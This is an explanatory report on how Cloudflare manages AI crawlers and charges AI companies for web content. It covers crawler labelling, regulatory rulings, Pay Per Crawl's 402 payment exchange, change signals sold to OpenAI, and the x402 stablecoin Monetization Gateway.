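Google has also begun to meet the condition on AI summaries. In June 2026 it started testing a control that lets site owners opt out of AI Overviews and AI Mode, its chatbot-style search. The control applies to a whole domain, and page-level choices are due in March 2027. According to PPC Land, no major operator was providing the page-by-page training reports in August. Cloudflare therefore awarded the label partly based on promises, unless all three companies built the reports in the next three weeks.

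The arrangement spares owners a painful choice, but it gives up a network's ability to block crawlers, which a text file lacks. Rijo points out that the Accountable crawlers still fetch the page, and that what happens afterwards depends on the operator keeping its word. An owner who wants to sell training rights to Google therefore can't withhold pages from it while staying in search, and has to rely on Google's promise, on Cloudflare withdrawing the label if Google breaks that promise, or on the law.

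### The UK competition ruling

The law has developed furthest in the United Kingdom, where Google has about 90% of the search market. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave Google a special designation that covers AI Overviews and AI Mode and lets the regulator impose binding rules on the company. On 3 June 2026 it imposed its first such rule on the treatment of publishers. PPC Land reports that Google began testing its opt-out from AI search features the same day. The rule's main obligations became binding on 3 December 2026.

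In its submission to the CMA, Cloudflare had asked the regulator to go further and require Google to use separate crawlers for search and AI, which it called the only workable technical solution. It objected that the CMA's proposal let Google define and build the publishers' controls, even though Google had an interest in keeping its supply of data. Separate crawlers would let site owners enforce their choice at the firewall, whereas the control Google introduced relies on Google to enforce it. Cloudflare would also benefit from separate crawlers because it sells firewall services.

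In November 2026 Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic said they would honour a single robots.txt entry refusing AI training, according to TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan*. An Anthropic engineer wrote the technical draft. Anthropic has started to implement it, OpenAI promises to follow within months, Microsoft will begin on 1 February 2027, and Google aims to start that year. Meta called the signal an important step but has not committed to it. Site owners will no longer have to name every crawler separately. The entry does not stop anyone fetching a page, so owners who want to charge for access will still need a firewall.

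### Cloudflare as gatekeeper

Cloudflare decides which crawlers count as Verified, what each one is for and whether a mixed-use crawler is Accountable. Because so many sites use its network, those decisions can determine whether a new AI company has access to much of the web. Lee and Becker present this as a strength and call the threat of losing trusted status "a deterrent with teeth". Cloudflare also sells services to many of the AI companies it judges, which gives it reasons to be lenient with some of them.

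Cloudflare replies that the site owner has the final say. All customers can change their settings, its directory of verified bots is public, and it says it is making verification more open. This is a good answer for owners who study the options, but many people never change a default, and few could check whether Google keeps to the four conditions. The events of 2026 also show how much depends on one company's judgement. Within 11 weeks Cloudflare announced that it would block Googlebot on sites that refused training, set terms for an exemption, and exempted Google, Apple and Microsoft. Lee and Becker had complained that mixed-use crawlers gave established search companies an unfair advantage. Those companies still have their mixed-use crawlers, while a small search engine would have to build the same reports and opt-outs with far less money.

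Archives and researchers may lose access even if no one meant to exclude them. The robots.txt file that Cloudflare offered to manage for its customers disallowed CCBot, the crawler of the non-profit Common Crawl. Common Crawl publishes a free archive of web pages that academics use and AI developers have trained models on. Both groups use the same archive, so a site owner can't block CCBot for developers and allow it for academics. BotBase's 11 behaviours don't include archiving or academic research. Web archives also reproduce content in full, and Lee and Becker write that a bot that does so cannot be Verified.

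Owners can make exceptions for particular crawlers, but Bot Preference Sync does not read exceptions set in custom firewall rules. An owner who wants the file to match them has to turn the feature off and edit the file by hand. Lee and Becker acknowledge that asking all automated visitors to identify themselves conflicts with the need of small sources of traffic for privacy, and they suggest exploring ways to limit traffic without revealing who sent it.

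### Losing visibility by accident

The July plan could also have removed sites from AI answers without their owners noticing. *Cloudflare just changed the AI crawler defaults*, a blog post from before the revision, warned that the "Agent" category covered software that opens pages to answer a user's question. New sites would have blocked this software by default on the pages that earned them money. SSW, a software consultancy, advises owners to decide separately whether to block training crawlers and search crawlers. Blocking a training crawler is a licensing decision, but blocking OpenAI's search crawler removes a site from ChatGPT's search answers, and a site that blocks Perplexity's crawler loses citations there.

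Some evidence suggests that blocking AI crawlers reduces publishers' traffic. PPC Land describes research from Rutgers Business School and the Wharton School in which news publishers that blocked AI crawlers through robots.txt lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks. The same body of work also gives a 23.1% loss in monthly visits, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Publishers that chose to block may also have differed from the others in ways that affected their traffic. Even so, a publisher would be unwise to assume that blocking won't reduce its traffic, and income from licences has to make up for any visitors it loses.

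Cloudflare's August revision dealt with much of this objection, since new sites no longer block agents by default. The remaining danger is that "Block" now affects Googlebot, which it did not do before September.

### Crawlers that hide

Blocking also gives operators a reason to disguise their crawlers, because a declared training crawler is refused or charged, while one that imitates a browser may get the page for free. Cloudflare's main deterrent is that an operator caught abusing its access loses Verified status and the access it allows across Cloudflare's network. Cloudflare also says that its blocks cover unverified bots that behave like training crawlers, and that it will publish examples of good and bad conduct by AI bots.

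That threat should matter most to large companies that need lasting access to many sites and have a reputation to lose, and less to an operator that can easily switch identities. Cloudflare can't count the disguised crawlers it fails to detect, so nobody knows how much content crawlers still take without paying. If hiding stays cheap, it limits what an owner can charge, because a developer willing to hide will compare the price of a page with the cost of getting past the firewall.

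## Pay Per Crawl: charging for each page fetched

Pay Per Crawl is Cloudflare's system for charging AI developers each time their crawlers fetch a page. Cloudflare opened it as a private beta on 1 July 2025, when it began blocking training crawlers by default. The company later planned to build Human Native's technology into the system. Cloudflare's *Introducing pay per crawl* (2025) presented the system as a third option for publishers, besides letting AI crawlers in for free or shutting them out.

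The system uses a web status code that had gone unused for decades. A server begins every reply with a three-digit status code, such as 200 for success or 404 for a missing page. Code 402, "Payment Required", first appeared in the web's technical standard in 1997 with a note reserving it for future use, according to a blog post by Godberry Studios. The note didn't specify how a server should state a price or how a visitor should pay, so Cloudflare devised its own way of doing both.

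### One paid fetch, step by step

Before its crawler can buy anything, an AI developer needs a Cloudflare account linked to Stripe, a payments company. The crawler must also sign its requests with Web Bot Auth, so that an impostor can't run up charges in its name. Cloudflare's *Crawl pages*, a guide for developers, explains what happens next. For a page that costs one cent, the exchange goes like this:

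1. The crawler sends a signed request for the page.
2. Cloudflare withholds the page and replies with status 402 and the header `crawler-price: USD 0.01`.
3. The crawler repeats its request and accepts the price by adding `crawler-exact-price: USD 0.01`.
4. Cloudflare delivers the page with status 200 and the header `crawler-charged: USD 0.01`, and records the charge.

A crawler can avoid the initial refusal by including a `crawler-max-price` header in its first request. If the developer sets the maximum at five cents and the page costs one, Cloudflare delivers the page and charges one cent. If the page costs ten cents, the crawler gets a 402 response with the price. Setting a maximum is more practical for a crawler that fetches millions of pages, because each affordable page takes one request instead of two.

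Failed requests cost nothing. They return a `crawler-error` header with one of 11 codes that identify the problem, such as an offer that doesn't match the price. Cloudflare introduced these codes in December 2025, according to its notice of changes, *Pay Per Crawl (Private beta)* (2025). It also began requiring crawlers to include the price header in the signed part of the request, so that nobody could alter an offer or reuse an old request with a different price.

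Cloudflare acts as merchant of record, meaning that it formally makes the sale, bills the developer and pays the site owner. It adds up the recorded charges and pays owners monthly, once their earnings pass a minimum. This arrangement matters when each sale is worth a cent or less, because neither side could afford to invoice the other for single pages. Cloudflare's *AI Crawl Control* documentation says that owners can't see their accumulated earnings on their dashboard and must ask Cloudflare for the figure. Developers have to set their own spending limits, and Cloudflare's *Pay Per Crawl FAQ* says that they pay again every time a crawler returns to the same page.

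The payment buys a copy of the page but doesn't specify how the developer may use it. The price headers have no field for permitted uses, and in its launch post Cloudflare listed separate licences for training, search and other purposes among the problems it had yet to solve. At a flat price, a developer pays the same whether it trains a model on the page or quotes it once in an answer. Human Native's sellers, by contrast, could license a work for one use and refuse another.

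### What the site owner controls

The owner chooses one of three settings for each crawler. "Allow" gives free access, "Charge" requires payment of the price, and "Block" denies access with no option to pay. A newspaper that has already licensed its articles to one AI developer could allow that company's crawler and charge the others.

"Charge" also blocks any crawler whose operator has no billing account with Cloudflare. The crawler receives a 402 instead of the page, and the operator learns that it could pay for access, which it would not learn from an ordinary refusal. An owner willing to sell therefore gives up little by choosing "Charge" over "Block", even if no crawler ever pays.

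Cloudflare warns that charging search engine crawlers may harm a site's visibility in search results. Unless Google agrees to pay, setting Googlebot to "Charge" blocks it. Pay Per Crawl therefore offers no safe way to collect money from Google, which sends most sites the largest share of their visitors.

At launch, each site had a single price for all its pages. That is simple to set up but suits few publishers. Suppose a newspaper has an investigation that took six months and a weather page that anyone could reproduce. If it sets the price low enough to sell the weather page, it charges almost nothing for the investigation, and if it raises the price to suit the investigation, buyers will skip the weather page.

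Cloudflare relaxed this rule in December 2025. Owners can now make some pages free, such as a home page whose links lead crawlers to paid articles. They can also turn on dynamic pricing, which lets the site's software set a price for each page. A sample script in the documentation charges $3.14 for pages in one section, nothing in another, and the site's default price everywhere else. The default price must be at least $0.001.

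The FAQ still says that an owner can't set different prices for different crawlers. This may apply only to the standard settings, because the documentation also says that an owner's software can set a price based on details of the incoming request. A publisher with a capable technical team could probably charge a training crawler more than a search crawler, while a publisher without one can only set a single price and list the pages that are free.

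Two other conditions limit who can use the system. Cloudflare applies its general blocks before Pay Per Crawl, so "Block AI Bots" stops a crawler before it receives a price. Owners have to turn that setting off before they can charge, which may let in some crawlers it would have stopped. Cloudflare's plan comparison lists charging only under enterprise plans with bot management. In its launch post, Cloudflare mentioned sites too small to negotiate their own deals, but many of those sites probably don't have such a plan.

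### Refusing a crawler with an offer to talk

In August 2025, *The next step for content creators in working with AI bots*, by Allen, Kini and Whiteside, announced that any Cloudflare customer on a paid plan could refuse a crawler with a 402 status code and a custom message, such as an email address for licensing enquiries, without using the payment system. Cloudflare's *Enhanced crawler insights and custom 402 responses* (2025) gives "Please contact the site owner for access" as an example.

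These exchanges involve no payment. Someone at the AI company has to notice the message, decide that the content is worth having and get in touch, and then the two sides negotiate as they would have anyway. The messages are also free text, which is awkward for a company whose crawler may receive thousands of them, all worded differently.

Allen and colleagues planned to add structured information about a page's value, freshness and licensing terms. Pay Per Crawl also needs this information, because developers must accept a price before their crawlers have fetched the page. Cloudflare gives verified crawlers a list of the sites that charge them, but it contains only domain names. Human Native had indexed and tested collections so that buyers could judge them before paying, and this is probably the most useful thing its team could add to the system.

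In the same post, Allen and colleagues reported that Cloudflare's customers were already sending more than a billion 402 responses on an average day. A 402 goes to a crawler that has not paid, and a crawler that keeps asking without paying adds to the total every time. The figure shows that site owners were turning away a great deal of traffic with a request for payment, but it doesn't measure how many of those requests led to a sale.

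### What a site could earn

A site's income from Pay Per Crawl is the number of fetches that crawlers pay for, multiplied by the price per fetch. For example, suppose a hypothetical magazine's site receives 500,000 fetches a month from crawlers set to "Charge". If the price is one cent and crawlers pay for 10% of those fetches, or 50,000, the magazine earns $500 a month. The table repeats the calculation for other prices and paid shares, before any fees.

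| Price per fetch | 1% of fetches paid | 10% of fetches paid | All fetches paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | $50 | $500 | $5,000 |
| $0.001 (Pay Per Crawl's minimum) | $5 | $50 | $500 |
| $0.00001 (a thousandth of a cent) | $0.05 | $0.50 | $5 |

The bottom row uses a price that Matthew Prince has mentioned. In September 2026 he told The Verge's Decoder podcast that a crawler could pay "a thousandth of a penny" or some other fraction of a penny for access, according to *Cloudflare CEO expects bot traffic to hit 1,000 times human* (Rijo, 2026). He was describing a broader plan for payments by software and may have meant the figure only as an illustration. It is a hundredth of Pay Per Crawl's minimum. At that price, the magazine would need 50 million paid fetches a month to earn $500.

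The table also makes the choice look easier than it is, because the price affects the number of paid fetches. If the magazine raises its price from a tenth of a cent to one cent, it earns more only if it keeps over a tenth of those fetches. An owner can't reliably predict how many will remain without trying several prices.

Even willing buyers would probably fetch fewer pages once they had to pay. Conroy, in *Making AI search smarter*, a Cloudflare post from July 2026, estimates that more than half the crawl traffic from well-behaved bots goes to pages that haven't changed. A developer that pays for every visit has a good reason to cut those visits first. If the magazine lost half its paid fetches this way, its $500 would fall to $250, although its servers would have less work.

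### Has anyone paid?

There is little public evidence that large AI companies pay for pages through Pay Per Crawl. On launch day, Plagiarism Today's *Cloudflare Launches Tool to Monetize AI Crawlers* (2025) said it was unclear whether any had signed up. A year later, Weiss and colleagues reviewed Cloudflare's progress but named no company that had paid through the system and gave no figure for what any publisher had received. Customers may have asked for confidentiality, or the private beta may have been too small to report on. Still, Cloudflare would have had good reason to publicise any large buyer willing to be named.

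Prince says OpenAI does pay for a related service, which gives its crawler hints about when pages have changed (Southern, 2026, *Cloudflare CEO Likens AI Agent Optimization To A New Version Of SEO*). Buying this service does not commit OpenAI to paying for the pages themselves.

There is better evidence about sellers. In February 2026 Stack Overflow (2026), a question-and-answer site for programmers, said on its podcast that it was launching a Pay Per Crawl model with Cloudflare. A week later, it described the approach as "yes, if", meaning that a crawler may have the content if its operator pays. It added that this would complement traditional data licensing, not replace it. A site with a large, well-known archive can negotiate directly with the biggest developers and use Pay Per Crawl for the rest, so its participation doesn't show that fetch fees could support a publisher on their own.

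Something Inc., a marketing agency, lists Condé Nast, Time, the Associated Press, Reddit and Pinterest among the organisations using AI Crawl Control, Cloudflare's wider set of tools for monitoring and blocking crawlers. A publisher can use those tools without charging crawlers, so the list doesn't show which of these organisations charge. The agency also notes that nobody had published what the 402 responses were worth in dollars to a publisher smaller than the Associated Press.

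In November 2026, 16 months after launch, Cloudflare's documentation still described Pay Per Crawl as a closed beta that customers had to apply to join. By then the company had opened a beta of Pay Per Crawl's successor, which Cloudflare's *Pay Per Use* (2026) describes as paying publishers according to how AI companies use their content.

### What a fetch is worth

The slow start may be partly due to the risk Tom Bowman raised, that AI companies will bypass the few sites that insist on payment. Sites with unique content are in a stronger position. Rijo reports that under Prince's plan, local news and unusual communities such as Reddit would get the highest prices.

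Other critics object to charging per fetch. Anthony Katsur, chief executive of IAB Tech Lab, which develops technical standards for digital advertising, told Digiday in 2025 that a publisher would be paid only once for a crawl that could supply 10,000 or even 50,000 queries. At one cent a fetch, the publisher would earn a fifty-thousandth of a cent for each of 50,000 answers. Katsur accepted that crawlers return to pages, but said they do so too rarely to bring in meaningful revenue. He was promoting a rival system that charges per query, but that does not affect the arithmetic.

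Cloudflare came to much the same view. In July 2026 Conroy called crawling "a crude measure of value", because an AI company might crawl a page once and cite it in thousands of answers, or crawl it repeatedly and never use it. The publisher receives too little for a page that is cited that often, and a developer that pays for pages it never uses has another reason to stay away. A higher price would help publishers whose pages turn out to be popular, but neither side knows in advance which pages those will be.

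These objections apply most strongly to training and search indexes, where a developer collects a page once and keeps using the copy. When an agent opens a page to answer one person's question, one fetch corresponds roughly to one use. Charging by the fetch makes more sense there, provided the developer doesn't store the page and reuse it for other people's questions. In its launch post, Cloudflare imagined giving a research assistant a budget to buy the best sources on a medical or legal question as it worked.

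## Telling AI companies which pages have changed

A crawler has to fetch a page again to detect whether it has changed. Cloudflare's planned AI Index service would notify developers of changes. When Allen and Smith announced the Human Native deal, they presented the service as a way to avoid these repeat visits. Cloudflare had opened a private beta of it less than four months earlier.

Cloudflare's *An AI Index for all our customers* (2025) describes a searchable index that the company would build for any customer who turned the feature on. Cloudflare would split the site's pages into passages, convert them into a form that AI software can search by meaning, and keep the index up to date. The site's owner would decide which pages to include and who could use them, and could charge for access through Pay Per Crawl or x402. A developer could then search the index, download pages in bulk, subscribe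 to changes, or connect an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking AI software to outside data.

### Publish and subscribe

Software engineers call this last option "publish and subscribe". One party announces events as they happen, and everyone who has signed up receives the announcements. Suppose a newspaper corrects an article about a court case. Under Cloudflare's plan, the correction would reach an AI developer like this:

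1. The developer finds the newspaper in a directory of sites that have opted in, and subscribes to its updates.
2. The newspaper publishes the corrected article, and Cloudflare adds the new version to the site's index.
3. Cloudflare sends each subscriber a structured update, which software can read without having to interpret a web page.
4. The developer's software fetches the corrected article, paying for it if the newspaper charges, and replaces its old copy.

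Without a subscription, the developer has to guess how often to return. If a page changes once a month, a crawler that visits daily makes about 30 visits to find one change, and finds it half a day late on average. A crawler that visits monthly wastes no visits but finds the change about two weeks late on average. A change signal lets the crawler visit just once, within minutes of the change.

The web already has partial remedies. A site can list the date of each page's last change in a file called a sitemap, and a crawler can request that a server send a page only if it has changed since a given date. But the crawler still has to keep checking, and both methods depend on the site recording accurate dates.

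Cloudflare did not make clear whether the updates would contain a page's new text or only a notice to fetch it. It promised subscribers "content updates" in one passage and described notices of when to fetch a page in another. The difference affects payment, because if an update included the new text, subscribers would not fetch the page, and the site would have to charge for the subscription rather than for the fetch.

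The AI Index was also meant to let developers judge content before buying it, which Pay Per Crawl did not allow. Developers would use measures such as uniqueness, depth, relevance and popularity. Cloudflare did not explain how it would calculate these, but Human Native's staff had done similar work when testing datasets for buyers.

Cloudflare planned an Open Index that would combine participating sites, with bundles for subjects such as news or scientific research, so that developers wouldn't have to manage hundreds of subscriptions. Human Native had wanted to pool small publishers' material for much the same reason, but would have had to divide the proceeds. In the Open Index, each result would come from one site's index, and the payment would go to that site through Pay Per Crawl.

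### How much crawling finds nothing new

Conroy estimated that more than half of well-behaved bots' crawling goes to unchanged pages, and expects that share to rise as crawling grows. This wastes developers' computing power, and site owners pay to serve pages that the crawler already has.

Cloudflare's network normally protects sites from repeated requests by caching, or storing and delivering copies of popular pages. This works well for human readers, who mostly want the same few pages, but crawlers also request the rest of the archive. Research by Cloudflare and the Swiss university ETH Zurich found that more than 90% of the pages processed by large crawlers, such as Common Crawl's, had unique content, according to PPC Land. A cache is therefore less likely to hold the page a crawler requests, so the site's own server more often has to supply it.

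The estimate that half of crawling is wasted is plausible, since most old articles rarely change, but it depends on what counts as a change. A news page may show a new advertisement or list of popular stories on every visit while the article stays the same. A strict comparison would count the page as changed, but a developer who wants only the article would consider the visit wasted. Conroy doesn't give Cloudflare's definition. The figure also leaves out bots that Cloudflare doesn't consider well behaved, which may waste more.

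### The 2026 research programme

On 1 July 2026 Cloudflare launched a research programme to test whether change signals improve AI search. Conroy's announcement does not mention the AI Index, in which developers would subscribe to individual sites. The research programme gives Cloudflare a larger role, gathering signals from many sites and supplying them to "answer engines", AI search services that write an answer instead of returning a list of links.

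The signals come from customers, who can choose to share how fresh their content is, and from the human and bot traffic Cloudflare sees across its network. A site that wants attention, or charges for each fetch, could gain by announcing even trivial edits. Cloudflare can check for this by comparing the announcement with the pages the site delivers through its network.

Cloudflare said it would measure how much the signals help answer engines find fresher and better content, and how much unnecessary crawling they prevent. It promised to publish what it learned and planned to make the service widely available before the end of 2026. In return for taking part, site owners would see what people ask AI services and how their own content appears in the results.

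The programme covers only search. Cloudflare said it would not share any content, and that nobody would use anything from the programme to train foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. A developer that learns of a change still has to fetch the page, so the site can block the developer's crawler or charge it for access.

The restriction to search protects owners who object to training, but it leaves out most crawling. In the June 2026 figures from Weiss and colleagues, search-only crawlers and everything else together made less than 12% of crawler requests. If half of those requests were wasted and change signals eliminated all the wasted ones, total crawler requests would fall by no more than about 6%. Including mixed-use crawlers could save more requests, but it would make it harder to keep the signals from being used for training.

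### The arrangement with OpenAI

A week later, Cloudflare named OpenAI as a partner. In a press release on 8 July, Cloudflare (2026) announced a research pilot that would use "insights from participating websites" to help AI search engines discover and index pages. These insights included content freshness, traffic quality and actual page changes.

ChatGPT gives outdated or wrong answers when its index falls behind the web, and Google has a head start in keeping up. According to PPC Land (2026), Cloudflare data released in January 2026 showed that Google's crawler reached about 3.2 times as much web content as OpenAI's over two months. Change signals could help OpenAI narrow that gap without crawling everything more often. The Next Web's *Cloudflare spent a year blocking AI crawlers* points out that the pilot covered discovery, while OpenAI handled licensing through separate content deals.

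OpenAI can keep search apart from training more easily than Google can, because it has a separate crawler for each. But a notice that a page has changed would be equally useful for both purposes. PPC Land notes that the July release did not repeat the programme's promises about training and shared content, and gave no way to verify that OpenAI used the signals only for search.

On 15 October, Cloudflare (2026) presented its work with OpenAI as a way to find useful content, keep up with changes and make fewer wasted requests. Five days later, Southern (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Search Can Draw On More Pages After A Cloudflare Pilot* that Cloudflare's signals had helped OpenAI index hundreds of millions of new pages for ChatGPT search.

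That number is large, but hard to interpret without knowing how many of those pages OpenAI would have found anyway. It also doesn't measure either of the two outcomes Conroy had described. A bigger index is not necessarily fresher or better, and OpenAI's crawler presumably had to fetch every new page at least once, which adds to crawling. OpenAI could test the signals more directly by using them for a random half of the participating sites, then comparing the number of outdated copies and wasted visits in each half.

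Being in the index is useful to a site owner only if it brings benefits such as visitors or payment. ChatGPT still sends sites far fewer visitors than Google does, but a small site that OpenAI had never indexed may benefit, since ChatGPT's search could not have cited it before.

### Who receives the money and who consents

In November 2026 Prince said that OpenAI pays for these hints, Southern reported. The money almost certainly goes to Cloudflare. On Cloudflare's November earnings call, management described two ways to make money from Act IV, its group of products aimed at new business models for the internet. One was to help AI companies keep up with changing web content more efficiently. The other was to develop small payments or other compensation for publishers when agents use their information. OpenAI's fee fits the first, which does not involve paying publishers.

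Cloudflare could still pass some of the fee on to site owners, but it did not promise to do so when it launched the research programme. According to PPC Land, nothing in the July press release about the OpenAI pilot indicated that publishers would be paid either. The pilot offered them less strain on their servers, a better chance of appearing in AI answers and some information about what users ask.

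Cloudflare can reasonably argue that it is selling its own work, since it detects the changes and no single site could report changes to OpenAI from so much of the web. But the signals are valuable only because site owners keep publishing new material. The AI Index would have let those owners charge developers for access, whereas the arrangement with OpenAI gives Cloudflare something to sell even if the sites earn nothing.

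It is less clear whether owners must consent. The phrase "participating websites" suggests that they do. Conroy wrote that customers choose whether to share signals about freshness, but he did not say the same about Cloudflare's own observations of traffic. These could show OpenAI which of a publisher's pages attract the most readers, which the publisher might want to keep private even if it is happy to announce new articles. The July release did not state how an owner could join the pilot or how many sites were taking part.

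Website owners can still block OpenAI's search crawler from fetching their pages, whatever signals Cloudflare sends. Cloudflare now has an interest in whether its customers do so, because a change signal is worth little to OpenAI if its crawler can't open the page. Cloudflare also decides whether OpenAI's crawlers count as well behaved. Prince called OpenAI "a good actor" in September 2025, before it became a paying customer for change signals, so the payments don't explain that opinion, but they do give Cloudflare a financial reason not to change it.

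### Example: change signals and fetch fees

Under Pay Per Crawl, a site earns money even from visits that find nothing new, so change signals can reduce its income. The hypothetical magazine from the previous section sold 50,000 fetches a month. The table shows what would happen if half of those fetches found nothing new and perfect change signals eliminated them.

| | No signals | Signals, same price | Signals, doubled price |
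|---|---|---|---|
| Paid fetches a month | 50,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Fetches that find something new | 25,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Price per fetch | $0.01 | $0.01 | $0.02 |
| Magazine's monthly income | $500 | $250 | $500 |
| Developers' cost per useful fetch | $0.02 | $0.01 | $0.02 |

If the magazine keeps its price, it loses income and saves very little in return. If an average page is 100 kilobytes, 25,000 fewer fetches save 2.5 gigabytes of data, which usually costs well under a dollar to send.

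The magazine could double its price to make up the loss. Developers would then pay two cents for each useful fetch, as they did before the signals, when half the pages they bought hadn't changed. But they may refuse if other sites keep their old prices.

Cloudflare's fee for the signals worsens the conflict. If it charged the developers $100 a month for signals about this magazine, and the magazine kept its price at one cent, the developers would still save $150. The magazine would lose $250, and $100 of that would in effect go to Cloudflare.

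Few sites face this loss today, because there is little evidence that large AI companies pay per fetch. A site that lets crawlers in for free benefits from fewer wasted visits and loses no income. Signals may also lead crawlers to new pages they would have missed, and a site that charges could sell those fetches. Cloudflare is also testing payments to sites for appearing in AI answers, which would not depend on how often crawlers visit.

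### The first Act IV revenue

Cloudflare recorded its first revenue from Act IV products in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Cloudflare Inc Earnings*, a summary of the November call by the market research firm AlphaSense. The summary doesn't include the amount or any customer names. Cloudflare's total revenue for the quarter was $782.5 million, up 39% from a year earlier, according to MarketWatch's *Cloudflare's stock mounts a big comeback after fastest sales surge* (2026).

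The Act IV revenue may have come from OpenAI, if OpenAI began paying before Cloudflare's October announcement, or from another customer or product. The quarter ended on 30 September, about two weeks before the announcement. The research pilot was already running, but the companies had disclosed no commercial terms for it.

Management said Act IV could become Cloudflare's largest business over ten years, but could not say when the products would start to bring in substantial revenue. Investors will find it hard to track progress because Cloudflare doesn't publish revenue by business segment.

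Even before Act IV earns much, the prospect of selling content can help Cloudflare sell its other services. AlphaSense describes a European media company that switched to Cloudflare from a supplier it had used for 17 years, citing Cloudflare's bot management and its potential to help protect and make money from content. Management said, based on third-party data, that Cloudflare had added about 5% of the web to its network since 1 July. As more sites join, Cloudflare can detect changes across more of the web, which makes its signals more useful to OpenAI and other buyers.

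## The Monetization Gateway: software that pays for what it requests

The Monetization Gateway lets Cloudflare's customers charge any software, not only crawlers, for almost anything they keep online, such as a web page, a dataset, a tool for agents, or access to an API, which lets one program use another's services. Cloudflare opened a waiting list on 1 July 2026, a year after it launched Pay Per Crawl, and began a closed beta on 30 September. The company planned to make the gateway widely available by early 2027, according to *Cloudflare just announced a tool that lets businesses charge AI agents* (Grigera Naón, 2026).

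When Allen and Smith announced the Human Native deal, they said the new team would speed up Cloudflare's work on machine-to-machine transactions. In such a transaction, one program requests something from another, receives a price and pays it. A person may set the budget beforehand but doesn't approve each purchase.

It is unclear how much Human Native's team contributed to the Gateway. *Announcing the Monetization Gateway*, by Lohe, Ridgely and Papper, does not mention the start-up. According to The Defiant's *Cloudflare Launches Monetization Gateway for Stablecoin Payments via x402*, Will Papper joined Cloudflare from Syndicate, a blockchain company, to lead the effort.

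### Why card payments fail for tiny sums

The payments company Stripe normally charges US sellers 2.9% plus 30 cents for each card payment, according to stock3's *Why Cloudflare Is Betting on Stablecoins for Agentic Payments*. On a one-cent sale, the fee is about 30 times the price, and a seller loses money on any payment below about 31 cents.

Bundling solves this problem for regular customers. A thousand one-cent sales to the same buyer make a $10 bill, on which the card fee is 59 cents. Pay Per Crawl bundles charges this way, as cloud computing companies have long done. But the buyer needs an account, and an agent that has just found a useful service doesn't have one. Papper writes in *Announcing Cloudflare Wallets* that agents often give up at this point and leave a person to register and enter the card details.

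The Gateway instead uses stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold the value of a currency. Buyers pay in USDC, which is worth one US dollar. Each transfer goes directly from buyer to seller on a blockchain, a ledger shared by many computers. Lohe and colleagues call the fees negligible.

That is true for a payment of a dollar, but less so for one below a cent. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) puts the network fees for 136.7 million such payments at about $355,583, or roughly a quarter of a cent each. The Gateway's minimum price is a tenth of a cent, so at that average the fee would be more than twice the price. Buyers and sellers don't see this cost because the service that submits the payments covers it. If that subsidy ended, the smallest sales would not be worth making unless buyers settled many of them at once. Cloudflare has proposed a deferred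 payment scheme that could allow this.

### One x402 payment, step by step

The Gateway runs on x402, the open protocol that Cloudflare was already working on when it bought Human Native. Suppose an agent needs a dataset that costs five cents. Cloudflare's *x402*, a guide for developers, describes the exchange:

1. The agent requests the dataset as it would any web page.
2. The server replies with status 402 and a `PAYMENT-REQUIRED` header, which gives the price, the accepted token, the blockchain to use and the seller's address on it.
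3. The agent signs an authorisation to pay five cents to that address, then repeats its request with the authorisation in a `PAYMENT-SIGNATURE` header.
4. An outside service called a facilitator checks that the authorisation is valid.
5. The facilitator submits the payment to the blockchain, and the server delivers the dataset with a `PAYMENT-RESPONSE` header confirming it.

The authorisation works like a signed cheque that the facilitator can present on the seller's behalf without ever holding the money. Using a facilitator is optional, but it saves sellers from having to deal with the blockchain themselves.

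Unlike Pay Per Crawl, x402 doesn't require the buyer to have an account. The payment itself grants access, so sellers can accept buyers they know nothing about. Sellers who want to know more can still require a Web Bot Auth signature.

Cloudflare and the US cryptocurrency company Coinbase incubated the x402 protocol, which launched in May 2025, according to Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*. They later announced the x402 Foundation to promote it. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, launched the foundation as a standards group in April 2026 and now looks after the protocol. Lohe and colleagues count more than 25 industry members.

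In principle, this arrangement stops any one company from owning x402, but Coinbase still has a large role in the Gateway, which uses Coinbase's facilitator and settles payments on Base, Coinbase's blockchain.

### Writing a price rule

A seller chooses which addresses on its site to charge for, sets a price, and picks a wallet (software that controls digital tokens) to receive the money. According to VAR/LOG/CZ's *Cloudflare Monetization Gateway* (2026), a post on a Czech technology blog, prices can range from $0.001 to $100 per request. The seller can also limit the charge to requests from particular countries or kinds of software. Cloudflare checks the payment on its own network, so unpaid requests don't add load to the seller's server.

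One planned rule would charge only callers without an account, who would otherwise be refused. Existing customers could keep logging in as before. Another option is to charge verified bots and let everyone else in free. Human readers would pay nothing, but a crawler disguised as a browser would also get in free unless the site's firewall caught it.

Prices can be fixed or variable. With a variable price, the buyer authorises a maximum, and the seller's server reports the actual cost once it has done the work. Lohe and colleagues describe a service that charges $0.001 for each upload plus $0.01 per megabyte. An agent that had authorised up to $0.50 would pay $0.001 + (20 × $0.01) = $0.201 to upload a 20-megabyte file.

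The table applies Stripe's standard card fee to the same tariff.

| Size of upload | Price | Card fee | Left for the seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MB | $0.011 | $0.300 | −$0.289 |
| 20 MB | $0.201 | $0.306 | −$0.105 |
| 100 MB | $1.001 | $0.329 | $0.672 |

### Direct payment to the seller

With Pay Per Crawl, buyers pay Cloudflare, the merchant of record, which then pays site owners. With the Gateway, the buyer's money goes directly to the seller's wallet, and Cloudflare aims to complete each payment in under a second. Small sellers don't have to wait for their earnings to reach a minimum before getting paid.

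Direct payment also removes some protection for buyers. Card customers can dispute a charge and have it reversed, but stablecoin payments have no such procedure. The Gateway completes the payment only after the seller's server responds, which should protect a buyer from paying for a request that gets no answer, but it can't assess the quality of the answer. An agent that loses two cents on a bad search result can try another service, but few people would accept the same risk when buying a laptop. stock3 expects cards to remain the usual choice for larger consumer purchases.

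By mid-October, Cloudflare had not announced what fee, if any, it would take from these sales.

### The first sellers

Most of the first sellers offer computing or data services. Cloudflare's *Monetization Gateway beta* (2026) names three, including the company's own AI Gateway, which charges per request to AI models. Ceramic.ai, which also pays publishers through a separate Cloudflare programme, charges a fixed price to search its index of more than 40 billion web pages. Stocktwits sells data on investors' mood and on which shares are attracting attention.

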